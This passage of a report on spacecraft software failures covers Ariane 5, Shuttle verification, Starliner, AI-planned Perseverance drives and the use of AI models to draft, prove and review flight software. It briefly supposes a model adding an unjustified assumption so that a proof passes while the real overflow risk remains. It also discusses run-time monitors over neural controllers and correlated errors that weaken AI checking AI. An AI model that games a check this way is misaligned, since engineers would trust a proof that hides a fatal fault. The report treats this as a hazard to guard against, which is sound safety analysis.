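| Days after the failed burn | Size of the correction needed for a new attempt |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1 metre per second |
| 52 | 3 metres per second |
| 64 | 5 metres per second |

Jehn and colleagues also found that navigators could still bring the spacecraft to the right place even if a safe mode during the approach changed its velocity by half a metre per second in an unknown direction.

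Those figures are for a design meant to launch in 2012. BepiColombo launched in 2018 on a different route but arrived by the same general method. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* calls this method "weak stability capture" and describes it as a first at another planet. The mission also planned many small burns because a few long ones would have used too much propellant, and this gave controllers more chances to correct a bad burn.

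Repeated attempts have the same weakness as identical units. If the error is still in the software, a later burn may fail for the same reason. The time spent waiting in orbit may be more useful than the extra attempts, because engineers can use it to find the error.

No safe mode could have kept Ariane 5 intact while people on the ground studied the problem, because a rocket climbing through the air needs constant steering. Ariane 5 began to break up a little more than two seconds after its inertial units stopped.

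Fault protection, the part of a spacecraft that detects trouble and responds to it, can also go wrong. In autumn 2026 the American start-up Starfish Space lost contact with Otter 24C, its first Otter spacecraft. Boyle (2026) reports in *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission* that a glitch in the fault protection system ended the $15 million NASA mission to inspect dead satellites. Wall (2026) reports in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* that Starfish, NASA and the satellite company Astro Digital concluded that Otter 24C was "not recoverable". Starfish said the spacecraft had not completed all its objectives and that the company and NASA might pursue them on other flights.

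A glitch in fault protection could mean that the system overreacted to something harmless, as on Ariane 5, or that it failed to react to something serious. Making the system less sensitive would help in the first case but make the second worse. The loss shows that fault protection can itself destroy a spacecraft and needs to be tested as thoroughly as the systems it protects.

If an AI tool that drafts commands stops working, a satellite can usually continue with the last approved schedule, and an operator has hours or days to write the next one by hand. A rule that stops the tool after any error is therefore reasonable. But if a neural network is steering a spacecraft towards another, switching it off leaves the spacecraft drifting forward. The spacecraft needs another controller ready to take over, preferably one that does not share the first one's mistakes.

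### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

An operator might use one copy of a language model to draft commands and another to check them. This can catch some chance errors in wording, because the second copy may not repeat them. But if the model misinterprets what a command does, both copies will probably make the same mistake. The Shuttle's four main computers had the same weakness, because they all ran the same program.

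Using models from two companies seems closer to adding the Shuttle's fifth computer, but the companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time.

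Models with the same developer or a similar design tended to share more errors. But Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Accurate models often agree simply because they are right, so they used a measure that accounts for this, and still found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

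The 60% figure may be somewhat too high, because when the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake. Exam questions also differ from spacecraft commands, and newer models may behave differently. The findings are strong enough to reject the assumption that models make errors independently, but an operator cannot use them to predict how many errors a second model will miss.

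A second model that checks the first could miss many more errors if the two tend to fail on the same commands. Suppose each model gets one command in 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one command in 10,000, or once every 25 days at 400 commands a day. But if the second model were wrong on half of the commands that the first gets wrong, and made the same mistake in 60% of those cases, comparing their answers would miss three errors in every 1,000 commands, or more than one a day.

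An operator can measure this overlap by giving both models the same tasks with known answers and counting how often both make the same mistake. Each model's separate accuracy does not measure the overlap. The tasks should include unusual situations, because that is where the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students failed together.

A check that works in a different way is often better than an identical backup. A simulation of a satellite's battery can reject a plan that two language models have approved. But the simulation needs its own source for the battery's capacity. If all three use the same outdated figure, they may all approve a plan that drains the battery.

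### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a simple, separately checked program that blocks or replaces unsafe outputs of a more complex one. Lui Sha described a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, reliable one takes over before the system reaches a state in which the simple controller could not keep it safe.

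Suppose a neural network is steering an inspection satellite towards a dead one. Engineers have set a boundary around the dead satellite that the inspector must not cross. The inspector is 12 metres from the boundary and approaching at 0.20 metres per second. Its thrusters can reduce that speed by 0.002 metres per second every second. For a speed *v* and a deceleration *a*, the distance it needs to stop is:

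*v*² / (2*a*)

At its present speed, this is 0.20² / 0.004, or 10 metres. The monitor works as follows:

1. It reads the distance and speed from its own sensor.
2. It receives the network's next command before the thrusters do. In this case, the command would increase the speed to 0.25 metres per second.
3. It calculates the new stopping distance, 0.25² / 0.004, which is 15.6 metres.
4. It adds one metre for errors in the measurements, making 16.6 metres.
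5. Because this is more than the 12 metres available, it blocks the command and starts braking. From the present speed, the inspector needs 11 metres with the margin included, so it can still stop in time.
6. It reports the event to Earth. After several such events, it moves the inspector away to a safe distance and keeps the network switched off until people have investigated.

The monitor must act early, because full braking could not stop the inspector in time once it was eight metres from the boundary. Switching off the thrusters would not work at any distance, because the inspector would keep drifting at the same speed. From 12 metres away, it would cross the boundary in one minute. This calculation ignores the motion of the two satellites around the Earth, which a real monitor would have to include.

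Engineers can understand the whole monitor, which is its advantage over a second neural network. The monitor has a few inputs and one formula, and they can test it at every combination of speed and distance that matters. They can do this without knowing why the monitored network chose its command, and they do not have to repeat all of the work when they retrain that network.

The monitor still depends on equipment that the network may also use. If both read the same faulty sensor, the monitor will have the wrong distance and let a dangerous command through, so the monitor in the example has its own sensor. Blocking commands will not close a thruster that has jammed open, so a spacecraft might also need a separate valve to cut off the fuel.

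The monitor's main limit is that it catches only the hazards someone specified. It checks whether the inspector can stop before the boundary. It would allow the network to damage the dead satellite with thruster exhaust from outside the boundary, turn the inspector's antenna away from Earth, or waste its propellant through many small, permitted movements. Engineers can add rules for these and any other hazards they foresee, and NASA's list of recurring software hazards is a starting point.

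Engineers can also identify a hazard and then wrongly dismiss it. Ariane 5's engineers listed the conversion of BH as a risk but decided it needed no protection. A team choosing rules for a monitor could make the same mistake by omitting a rule because the network has never come close to breaking it.

Every added rule also brings a risk of false alarms. Suppose debris approaches the inspector from behind, and the inspector can avoid it only by crossing a corner of the boundary. A monitor that doesn't account for debris would block the one safe command. Engineers therefore have to compare the accidents a rule would prevent with those it might cause, including when the network is right.

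Ariane 5's shutdowns showed that the response needs as much attention as the rule that triggers it. Engineers should test the inspection satellite's braking manoeuvre from the highest speeds and shortest distances at which the monitor could start it, both with everything working and with a weak thruster and an inaccurate sensor.

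## Testing the complete system before it is used

Engineers could have found Ariane 5's software error on the ground. The original test plan was to connect real inertial units to a simulated flight of the whole rocket, but in 1992 the project decided to use a software model of the units instead.

### What the Ariane 5 tests covered

Two of the four levels of testing on Ariane 5's control system could have exposed the error. The first tested the inertial unit by itself. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, those tests covered environmental conditions rigorously and went beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. But nobody tested the unit under Ariane 5's countdown and flight conditions, because the unit's specification left out the trajectory.

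Engineers tested the complete Ariane 5 system at a simulation facility run by the company responsible for the whole rocket. They ran many closed-loop tests, in which the main computer's commands changed the simulated flight, and that flight determined the computer's next sensor readings. The tests covered the planned trajectory, unexpected rocket behavior or atmospheric conditions, and equipment failures. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced both inertial units.

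A model can send the main computer correct angles and velocities without running the real unit's program. BH overflowed inside that program, so the simulated flights could not reproduce the failure. The real units took part only in open-loop tests, which checked their electrical connections and basic communication with the main computer.

The Ariane 5 inquiry board accepted that engineers sometimes have to replace real equipment with a simulator, but only after they check that earlier tests have fully covered what the simulator leaves out. The engineers who ran the Ariane 5 system tests assumed that the equipment tests had covered the inertial units, but those tests had never simulated an Ariane 5 flight. The board found that reviewers had also missed this gap.

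### Two ways to include the real units

An inertial unit measures turns with gyroscopes and changes of speed with accelerometers. A motorised table can turn the unit as the rocket would turn, but no test bench can reproduce a rocket's long acceleration in every direction. The board described two ways around this:

- **Turntable and artificial signals:** The table turns the unit so that the gyroscopes respond to real movement, while electronics feed in artificial accelerometer signals. This is accurate but expensive.
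- **Artificial signals only:** Electronics replace the signals from both kinds of sensor. This is cheaper, but only as good as the simulation that produces the signals.

Both methods run the unit's complete software and most of its electronics. The project first chose the cheaper method, which would probably have been enough to find the error. BH depended on horizontal velocity, which the unit calculated from its accelerometer signals, and both methods simulate those signals.

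### The 1992 decision

The project gave four reasons for leaving the real units out of the closed-loop tests:

| Reason | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|
| Tests of the units by themselves should already have qualified them | Those tests did not include Ariane 5's trajectory |
| The artificial signals would be too imprecise to test the navigation software | Engineers could check precision separately, by analysis and computer simulation |
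| Only a model could simulate the failure of a unit | Engineers could use the model for those tests and real units for the others |
| The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further | A less precise test could still show whether the parts worked together |

The board considered these arguments technically valid but still disagreed with the decision. A system test is also meant to show that the whole system works for its particular use, and the board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate tests or earlier flights on Ariane 4 had already validated the units. It thought the project should have accepted lower accuracy in the test to meet all its other goals.

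A test could reveal this error without precise artificial signals. If BH grew by 1,100 a second, as in the invented example used earlier, it would pass its limit of 32,767 about 29.8 seconds after lift-off. If the artificial signals were 5% too low, BH would pass the limit about 1.6 seconds later, and the unit would still shut down well before the alignment software was due to stop.

Playing a recording of the predicted flight into one unit, without a closed loop, would have been enough to find the overflow, and the board said that such a test by the supplier would have exposed the failure. But a closed-loop test would also have shown the main computer reading diagnostic data as flight data and swinging the nozzles. Engineers who saw only a unit shutting down might have fixed only the BH overflow and left the rest of the problem in place.

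The board's recommendation R2 was to build a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, feed it realistic data and run complete closed-loop tests. It also called for complete simulations before every mission.

### Starliner's first flight

More than 20 years later, Boeing made a similar mistake with its Starliner capsule. Starliner launched without a crew on an Atlas V rocket on 20 December 2019, bound for the International Space Station. It was supposed to fire its thrusters 31 minutes into the flight to reach orbit, but the burn did not happen on time.

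The Starliner capsule scheduled its manoeuvres using a mission timer, which it set by reading the time from the rocket. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time in the last part of the countdown, but a coding error made the capsule read it before then. The timer was about 11 hours wrong, so after separating from the rocket the capsule behaved as if it were at a different point in the mission.

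Communication problems delayed the controllers' attempts to correct the course. They eventually got Starliner into a stable orbit, but it no longer had enough fuel to reach the station (Burghardt, 2020, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*). The capsule landed safely in New Mexico two days after launch.

The missed burn led engineers to search the software for other mistakes while Starliner was still in orbit. They found one in the code that chose which thrusters to fire after the service module separated from the capsule for the return to Earth. The error could have caused the service module to hit the capsule. Engineers corrected it in time, but they might not have looked for it before the capsule returned if the timer had worked.

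Boeing had tested Starliner's software with the Atlas V by sending electronics loaded with the flight software to the rocket maker's facility in Denver, but it ended the simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week* quotes John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, as saying that if the test had continued through the first burn, "we would have seen that we would have missed" it. Members of NASA's safety advisory panel had already questioned the lack of a full end-to-end test with the rocket, in an Orlando Sentinel report quoted in Main Engine Cut Off's *The Starliner Saga Continues* (2020).

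Boeing's team had chosen to test the mission in separate pieces. Mulholland denied that this was a deliberate shortcut and said other companies did the same. Testing in pieces lets engineers repeat a short test many times and start it in whatever conditions they want to study. But they have to set the starting values themselves. A test that begins just before the burn would normally start with a correct clock, so it cannot reveal that an earlier phase leaves the clock wrong.

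A longer test with the rocket would have found the timer error but not necessarily the thruster error, which affected a much later part of the mission. Boeing promised to run two simulations before every mission, one from launch to docking and the other from undocking to landing. The second could find an error like the one in the thruster code, but only if the simulated service module used its thrusters as the real one did.

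NASA and Boeing's joint review produced 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. The reviewers wanted each end-to-end test to use as much flight hardware as possible, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*. The Ariane board had recommended almost exactly the same thing in 1996. NASA and Boeing had completed all the actions from their review by June 2021, according to AIAA's *NASA, Boeing Close Out All Actions from Starliner Review* (2021).

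Even so, thrusters failed on Starliner's crewed flight in 2024. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that the investigation found hardware failures and gaps in qualification. An end-to-end software test with simulated thrusters can show that the computer fires them at the right time, but not how real thrusters will behave.

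### What static analysis adds

A test shows only what a program does with the inputs engineers tried. Ariane 5's software converted a 64-bit number, which had about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. Static analysis, such as the automatic range checks by Bertrane and colleagues, can cover every permitted input at once.

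Suppose, again with invented figures, that BH is 200 times the horizontal velocity in metres per second. A range-analysis tool multiplies both ends of the velocity range by 200 and compares the result with the limit of 32,767:

| Velocity range that engineers enter | Calculated range of BH | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Any number the 64-bit format can hold | Warning: the conversion may overflow |
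| 0 to 44 m/s (Ariane 4) | 0 to 8,800 | No warning |
| 0 to 220 m/s (Ariane 5) | 0 to 44,000 | Warning: the conversion may overflow |

The tool gives the right answer in all three cases, although the second is not evidence about Ariane 5. The first row may be the most useful, because the tool warns about BH even if nobody knows the trajectory. But a warning alone might not have saved Ariane 5, since its engineers already knew that BH was at risk. The tool's advantage is that they would have had to enter a maximum velocity to dismiss the warning, instead of relying on a general belief in a "large margin". A reviewer could then have compared that velocity with the new trajectory.

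Range analysis can also produce false alarms. If a program subtracts a number between 0 and 10 from itself, the answer is always 0, but a simple tool that uses only the ranges will calculate a range of −10 to 10. More advanced tools track how variables are related, which removes many of these false alarms. Engineers still have to examine the remaining warnings, and after dozens of false alarms they may dismiss a warning about a real error.

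### Proofs written by AI

Engineers can use formal proof to establish more complicated properties, for example that a program always keeps sending attitude data when its alignment task fails. They write the property in a mathematical language, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof.

Proving that software follows its specification used to be too expensive for most projects. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that they had done this for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, the Shuttle's 250,000 lines would have taken almost 600 person-years.

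Language models can now do much of this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications and had them write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which has powerful automatic proof tools, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, which automates less of the proof. Most of the tasks were much smaller than a flight program. Models have become considerably better at programming and mathematics since then, so these scores understate what they can do at the end of 2026.

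AI is well suited to writing proofs because nobody has to trust the model. The checker accepts only a valid proof, even if the model fails many times first. A conversion like that of BH, or the stopping-distance rule in a run-time monitor, would be a good place to start because each is short and has a clear requirement.

The checker cannot test whether the specification describes what the mission needs. Suppose engineers require a planning program never to let a satellite's battery fall below 30%. A program that always leaves the camera and radio off might meet this requirement and have a valid proof, but it would be useless. The specification must also list the work the plan has to get done.

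If a model cannot prove that converting BH is safe, it could add the assumption that BH never exceeds 32,767. The proof would then be easy and valid, but Ariane 5 would still be lost. People therefore need to read the specification and every assumption, even if they leave the rest of the proof to the checker.

Some assumptions are reasonable simplifications. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) examines the decision-making software of a simulated Mars rover that patrols a set of points on a map. It assumes that the rover has enough battery power to visit the points and operate its equipment. A proof could show that the rover chooses its destinations correctly, but a real mission would need separate evidence about the battery.

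Proof is less useful for learned software, which usually has no complete specification. Engineers can still use it to check the ordinary software around an AI tool, but they have to test the tool itself on realistic examples.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested an AI planner in real operations by having the Perseverance rover drive routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover as it moves. Human planners normally choose waypoints no more than 100 metres apart and send them to the rover. A bad choice can end a mission. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

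JPL's engineers gave Claude data and guidance from their years of driving the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Claude planned the routes using high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then built a path from ten-metre segments. It criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the drive commands in Rover Markup Language, a format rover teams have used since an earlier Mars mission.

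The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software, calculate where the rover would be and look for hazards along its route. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* reports in a caption that JPL also tested the waypoints on a full-scale model of the rover, but JPL mentions only the virtual copy.

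People also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Pictures the rover had taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly. The drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

The two drives covered 456 metres in total, and the second took two and a half hours. JPL's engineers estimate that planning with Claude will halve the time they spend on each route.

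JPL's description of the AI as creating the route without input from human planners is somewhat misleading. Besides the change at the sand ripples, human drivers planned the first part of the route on 10 December using pictures from the rover, as a map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows. AutoNav also chose the exact path between waypoints, but only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map.

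### Judging the drives by the Ariane standard

JPL avoided the main mistake of the 1992 decision in its test. Engineers simulated the actual commands for each drive before sending them to Mars, so they did not have to assume that a tool that had worked elsewhere would work for these drives. The simulation would probably have revealed a wrong distance or an impossible command.

Several of the safeguards also used different information. Claude worked from orbital pictures, the drivers had pictures from the ground, and AutoNav mapped the terrain as the rover moved. AutoNav could detect and steer around rocks too small to see from orbit. If all the safeguards had relied on the orbital map, a mistake in it could have misled them all.

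The simulation probably could not check the ground as thoroughly. It can calculate how the rover's wheels will behave on the terrain in its map, but if the map shows firm ground where there is loose sand, the calculation will be wrong however many variables it includes. People noticed the sand ripples, and neither JPL nor Anthropic credits the simulation with finding them.

The engineers checked 500,000 variables for each drive, but they tested only two routes, both in one area.

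Simulating a plan many times under different conditions is one way to learn more from it. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 simulations of a rover's planned visit to a site on the Moon, using random speeds because the rover's speed was uncertain. The rover finished within the 24-hour limit in 99.5% of the runs.

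In their system, a conventional planner chooses the route, and a language model only explains it to scientists or reruns the planner with new conditions. A mistake by the model therefore cannot directly produce a bad route, but it can mislead the people who approve the route. When GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations, Opus 4.8 graded 90.9% of them as faithful to the planner's results. When the two models swapped roles, the figure fell to 65.3%. Both the writer and the grader had changed, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to the explanations.

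JPL does not appear to have published a technical paper on the December drives, and Ho and colleagues cite only its news release. There is no sign of a later AI-planned drive. In October 2026, JPL still described Perseverance as driving between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". Without a record of Claude's drafts and the engineers' corrections, outsiders cannot tell which mistakes the simulation caught or missed.

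JPL could test the planner on many more routes in simulation without risking the rover. *MLNav* (2022) describes a JPL simulator that generates varied Martian terrain, produces artificial camera images and models how the rover slips and settles on the ground. It runs Perseverance's navigation software and can simulate many drives in parallel. To test the planner this way, engineers would also need artificial orbital images that leave out some of the hazards. They could then measure how often the planner sends the rover towards a hidden hazard, and how often AutoNav or a human reviewer prevents an accident.

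### Keeping the real model in the test

Teams that build systems around language models may be tempted to repeat the 1992 decision. Programmers often test a large system with a mock, a small program that replaces one component and returns prepared answers. The reasons for replacing a language model with a mock are much like the Ariane project's. The supplier has already tested the model, its answers vary from run to run, testers cannot make it produce a particular mistake on demand, and it is slower than the rest of the test.

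These are good reasons to use a mock for some tests. For example, engineers can have the mock produce a dangerous command every time and check that the run-time monitor always blocks it. But they should also run complete tests with the real model, from the operator's request to the simulated spacecraft's response, and repeat them whenever the model or the software around it changes.

A mock returns the kind of answer its programmers expected. Suppose a language model normally replies with a list of commands, but it cannot find the battery's charge and replies, "Warning: 2 values missing." The next program is written to read a command followed by a number. If it takes the 2 as a heater setting, it has treated a diagnostic message as data, as Ariane 5's main computer did, and no test with the mock would have revealed the error.

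## Independent checking of software

The Ariane 5 project itself decided to omit the real inertial units from its closed-loop tests, and its reviewers missed the resulting gap in testing. The Shuttle's flight software had to pass tests by a separate group whose job was to find faults in it. Feynman criticised much of what he examined, but he judged this checking and the attitude behind it to be "of the highest quality".

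### The checks Feynman praised

Programmers checked each new line of code, then whole sections, and widened the scope step by step until they had tested the complete system. They then handed it over as a finished product. The verification group took what Feynman called "an adversary attitude" and tested the software as if it were a customer. Using the new programs in simulators provided further checks.

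If the verifiers found an error after the handover, the team treated it as very serious and studied how it had arisen. Feynman reported only about six such discoveries in all the programming done for the Shuttle. The software group took an unexpected error as evidence that something was wrong with the way people wrote programs, whereas reviewers had come to consider unexpected damage to the O-rings normal.

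The group also held that testing measures a program's safety but does not create it. Programmers who rely on testers to catch their mistakes may take less care, and the testers will not catch everything.

Some managers had recently suggested cutting the tests, which were expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. Feynman warned against this because users kept asking for changes to suit new payloads, and even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. He thought NASA should save money by making fewer changes, not by testing each one less.

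His praise did not extend to the equipment connected to the computers. One type of temperature sensor sometimes failed, and NASA was still using it 18 months later, when two failed at once and stopped a launch. NASA used the same type again on a later flight.

### Errors that got through

Later assessments largely supported Feynman but also found dangerous errors. A National Research Council committee wrote the fullest, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), at NASA's request. IBM, which wrote the main software, found about 80% of errors before assembling each new version and 98% before releasing it. Sixteen errors reported in released versions since 1981 could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew. Eight of these had flown, but none had taken effect in flight. Twelve less serious errors occurred in flight, and three of them threatened the mission.

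In *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, Orr (2015), who had helped to verify the software, counted more than 300 errors that were in it when Challenger was lost and were found over the next 25 years. This count is less reassuring than Feynman's figure of six, but the two are compatible because Feynman's covered only surprises during verification. Most of the errors were probably minor, but in the software for ascent and re-entry, about one error in 50 could have killed the crew.

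The crew of the second Shuttle flight came across one of these in September 1981. They were practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers in the simulator froze:

1. In the simulation, the second of the three main engines failed, and a routine for redirecting fuel began to run.
2. About a second later the third engine failed, which restarted the routine before it had finished setting itself up.
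3. The routine used an invalid number to choose its next instruction and jumped into an unrelated part of the program.
4. All four computers ended up in an endless loop.

The fifth computer, which ran different software, took over successfully. But the Shuttle had already flown once with this error. The error appeared only if the third failure came between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it.

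Shuttle programmers learned to ask what happens if a task restarts before it has finished, but they may have learned the lesson too narrowly. Twelve years later, the National Research Council found that code inspections explicitly considered unusual situations only for tasks that might restart before finishing and for the conditions that end a loop. An earlier study for NASA by Herbert Hecht had found that rare conditions were the leading cause of the errors that appeared late in testing.

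After Challenger, IBM's team used what it knew about past errors to search for similar ones. It found several that had already flown, including one that could have cut off fuel to the steering thrusters during an abort. That error had been present on almost every mission, and switching to the fifth computer would not have helped. According to Orr, after flights resumed in 1988, nobody found another potentially fatal error that had already flown in the main software. This is good evidence that the search worked, although some errors may have stayed hidden until the Shuttle retired.

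The verifiers could also approve software that met its requirements exactly and still failed. In May 1992, the orbiter Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite when the routine for calculating its approach could not find an answer. The routine stored position and velocity more precisely than the limits it compared them with. Controllers saved the mission by sending up a suitable value from the ground. An IBM engineer said, correctly, that the company had coded the software properly. NASA's requirements had specified the mismatched precision.

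### The silent safety programme

NASA's wider safety staff had much less influence than the software verifiers. The Rogers Commission, which described a "silent safety program", noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference about the O-rings, and none sat on the team that made the final launch decisions.

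Understaffing was part of the problem. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency but had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on Shuttle safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth. After NASA declared the Shuttle operational, the safety offices at Marshall lost staff even as the number of flights grew.

The organisation was also at fault. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware that Bunn's staff checked. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its project offices to report most safety problems and trends to the Shuttle program manager. Bunn later said of the O-ring damage records that "the data just jumps off the page at you," but nobody had compared the damage over time.

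An independent office would not automatically have solved this, because Bunn's staff needed time and expertise as well as freedom from the managers they were checking. The staff could have plotted the damage without anyone's permission, and they still wrote in their own problem reports that the joint had a reliable backup.

The National Research Council found in 1993 that NASA was repeating some of the same mistakes with software. A guideline on software safety had been in draft for four years because NASA required everyone to agree on it. The Johnson centre had assigned one civil servant to software safety, which the committee thought was only enough to cover attending meetings.

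### How NASA's independent programme arose

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), a separate organisation checks software in addition to the developer's own checks. NASA OIG's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit by the agency's inspector general, traces the programme to the recommendations that followed Challenger. In 1988 another National Research Council committee learned that the company developing the Shuttle's software was also verifying it, and recommended giving the job to an organisation outside the Shuttle programme.

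Progress on independent checking was slow. The Shuttle's managers hired an outside contractor, Intermetrics, but planned to drop it by October 1992. The 1993 committee objected in an interim report, and NASA kept the contract. Meanwhile, Congress had told NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for an independent verification and validation (IV&V) facility, which opened in Fairmont in 1994.

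Both the committee and the inspector general describe three kinds of independence:

| Kind | Definition | The Shuttle's IV&V in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers did not develop the software, and they use their own tools and tests | Good |
| Managerial | The checkers work outside the project and decide what to examine, how, and which problems to pursue | Little |
| Financial | Someone outside the project controls the checkers' budget | Little |

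The Endeavour problem shows why technical independence was not enough. Intermetrics had built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the main software mixed levels of precision. To save money, the Shuttle programme limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which did not include the approach routine. The committee thought a full analysis might well have found the error.

### Whether it finds serious errors, and at what cost

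Intermetrics found seven potentially fatal errors concerning aborted launches. The programme accepted six of these as risks instead of fixing them immediately. Intermetrics also reported four errors at the connection between the main and backup software. One could have shut down all the main engines, and the other three could have destroyed the orbiter if the crew had needed the backup during an abort.

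NASA credits its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme with finding more than 100 issues in the two most severe classes during 22 years of work on the Shuttle. For the mission that took the Curiosity rover to Mars, NASA says the programme found 952 issues, including 21 in the most severe class and 60 in the next. Developers accepted more than 90% of the programme's findings.

These counts come from the programme itself and do not show how many of the errors the developers would have found later. Comparing projects with and without IV&V would be misleading, because NASA chooses projects for IV&V where failure is most likely and would do the most damage. There is strong evidence that independent checkers find dangerous errors, but only weak evidence of how many accidents they prevent.

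The Shuttle's managers argued that IV&V did not reduce the risk enough to justify its cost, $3.2 million out of about $100 million a year for software. A rough calculation suggests that this was a reasonable question. A later risk assessment cited by Orr put the chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400 per flight. With eight flights in 1992 and a new orbiter costing about $1.7 billion, the expected loss was about $3.1 million a year for the orbiter alone. If dropping IV&V had doubled the risk, the added expected loss would have roughly equaled the savings, before counting seven lives and years of delay. With those included, IV&V was worth its cost even if it prevented only a small part of the risk.

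Funding remained a problem after NASA had its own facility. In 2014 the agency picked 17 projects for IV&V but could fund only 13. The NASA OIG objected more to the overheads than to the checking. Overheads had taken a third of the previous year's $37.5 million in funding. In 2010 the programme paid $993,000 to replace the roof of a building that NASA did not own.

The communications satellite TDRS-K was among the projects that did not receive full independent verification and validation (IV&V). Its managers arranged extra checks by people who had not written the software, but the project still controlled the checkers' work and budget. After launch, gyro noise interfered with the satellite's attempt to reach its proper orbit, and controllers had to send it a software fix. The inspector general acknowledged that the problem might have gone undetected even with full IV&V.

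### Judging the substance of an argument

Ariane 5 had many reviews, some with outside experts. In recommendation R9, the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board called for people from outside the project to take part in reviews of specifications, code and the documents justifying them. It also wanted reviewers to judge the substance of the arguments instead of just confirming that someone had done the checks.

A reviewer who only confirmed that the checks had taken place could have stopped after finding the analysis of Ariane 5's seven risky variables on file. A reviewer following R9 would have asked what velocity was used to claim that BH, the value that later overflowed, had a large margin.

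The Shuttle's software inspections had a similar weakness. The National Research Council found that they mostly compared two descriptions of the same software, such as its requirements and its design. Two descriptions can agree and still both be wrong for the mission, as Endeavour's were.

Reviewers also have to consider what a program leaves out. Prokop (2024), in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, examined 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace. In hindsight, extra code could have averted 40% of them, but its absence would have been hard to notice by reading or testing the existing code. Prokop therefore recommends setting aside time to test unusual conditions.

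R9 is demanding because reviewers need to know the subject and have the reasons in writing. The 1993 committee struggled to learn how people made decisions about the Shuttle's software, since much of that knowledge passed from one person to another on the job. The committee warned that the programme could lose this knowledge as people retired or moved on.

### When AI writes, tests and reviews

A project can now have one AI model write a program, test it and review it in three separate sessions. This resembles the Shuttle's arrangement of programmers and verifiers, but the three sessions may share a misunderstanding. Suppose a satellite must close its camera shutter when the Sun comes within 30 degrees of "the forward axis". The engineers mean the direction the camera points, but the model takes it to mean the front of the satellite. It then writes both the code and 500 tests based on that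 reading, and the program passes every test.

A second model might avoid this mistake, but models from different companies share many errors. A better check would use different information. For example, an engineer could use the camera's position on the satellite to calculate where sunlight enters it, without reading the code or the model's interpretation of the requirement.

Managerial independence depends on who directs the AI reviewer. If the developers write its instructions and choose the files it receives, they determine what it can find. A model asked only whether the code meets its requirements may not check whether those requirements suit the mission. The independent team should write the reviewer's instructions itself and have access to everything, including the reasons behind earlier decisions.

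Financial independence is also a concern with suppliers, because a company that sells both the tool that writes code and the tool that checks it might be slow to publicise a weakness in the first. Intermetrics was in a similar position because it also supplied the compiler that translated the Shuttle's programs into instructions for the computers, but it still reported errors in its own product. A supplier with a conflict of interest can do honest work, but a project should not have to rely on that.

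The best argument for AI reviewers is that they could do checks that projects now skip. Intermetrics left part of its precision analysis unfinished for lack of money and time. A language model could examine all 3,400 places, explain what each calculation does and pick out the most suspicious for people to study. Even if it missed some errors, this would be better than leaving every function outside the safety-critical group unexamined.

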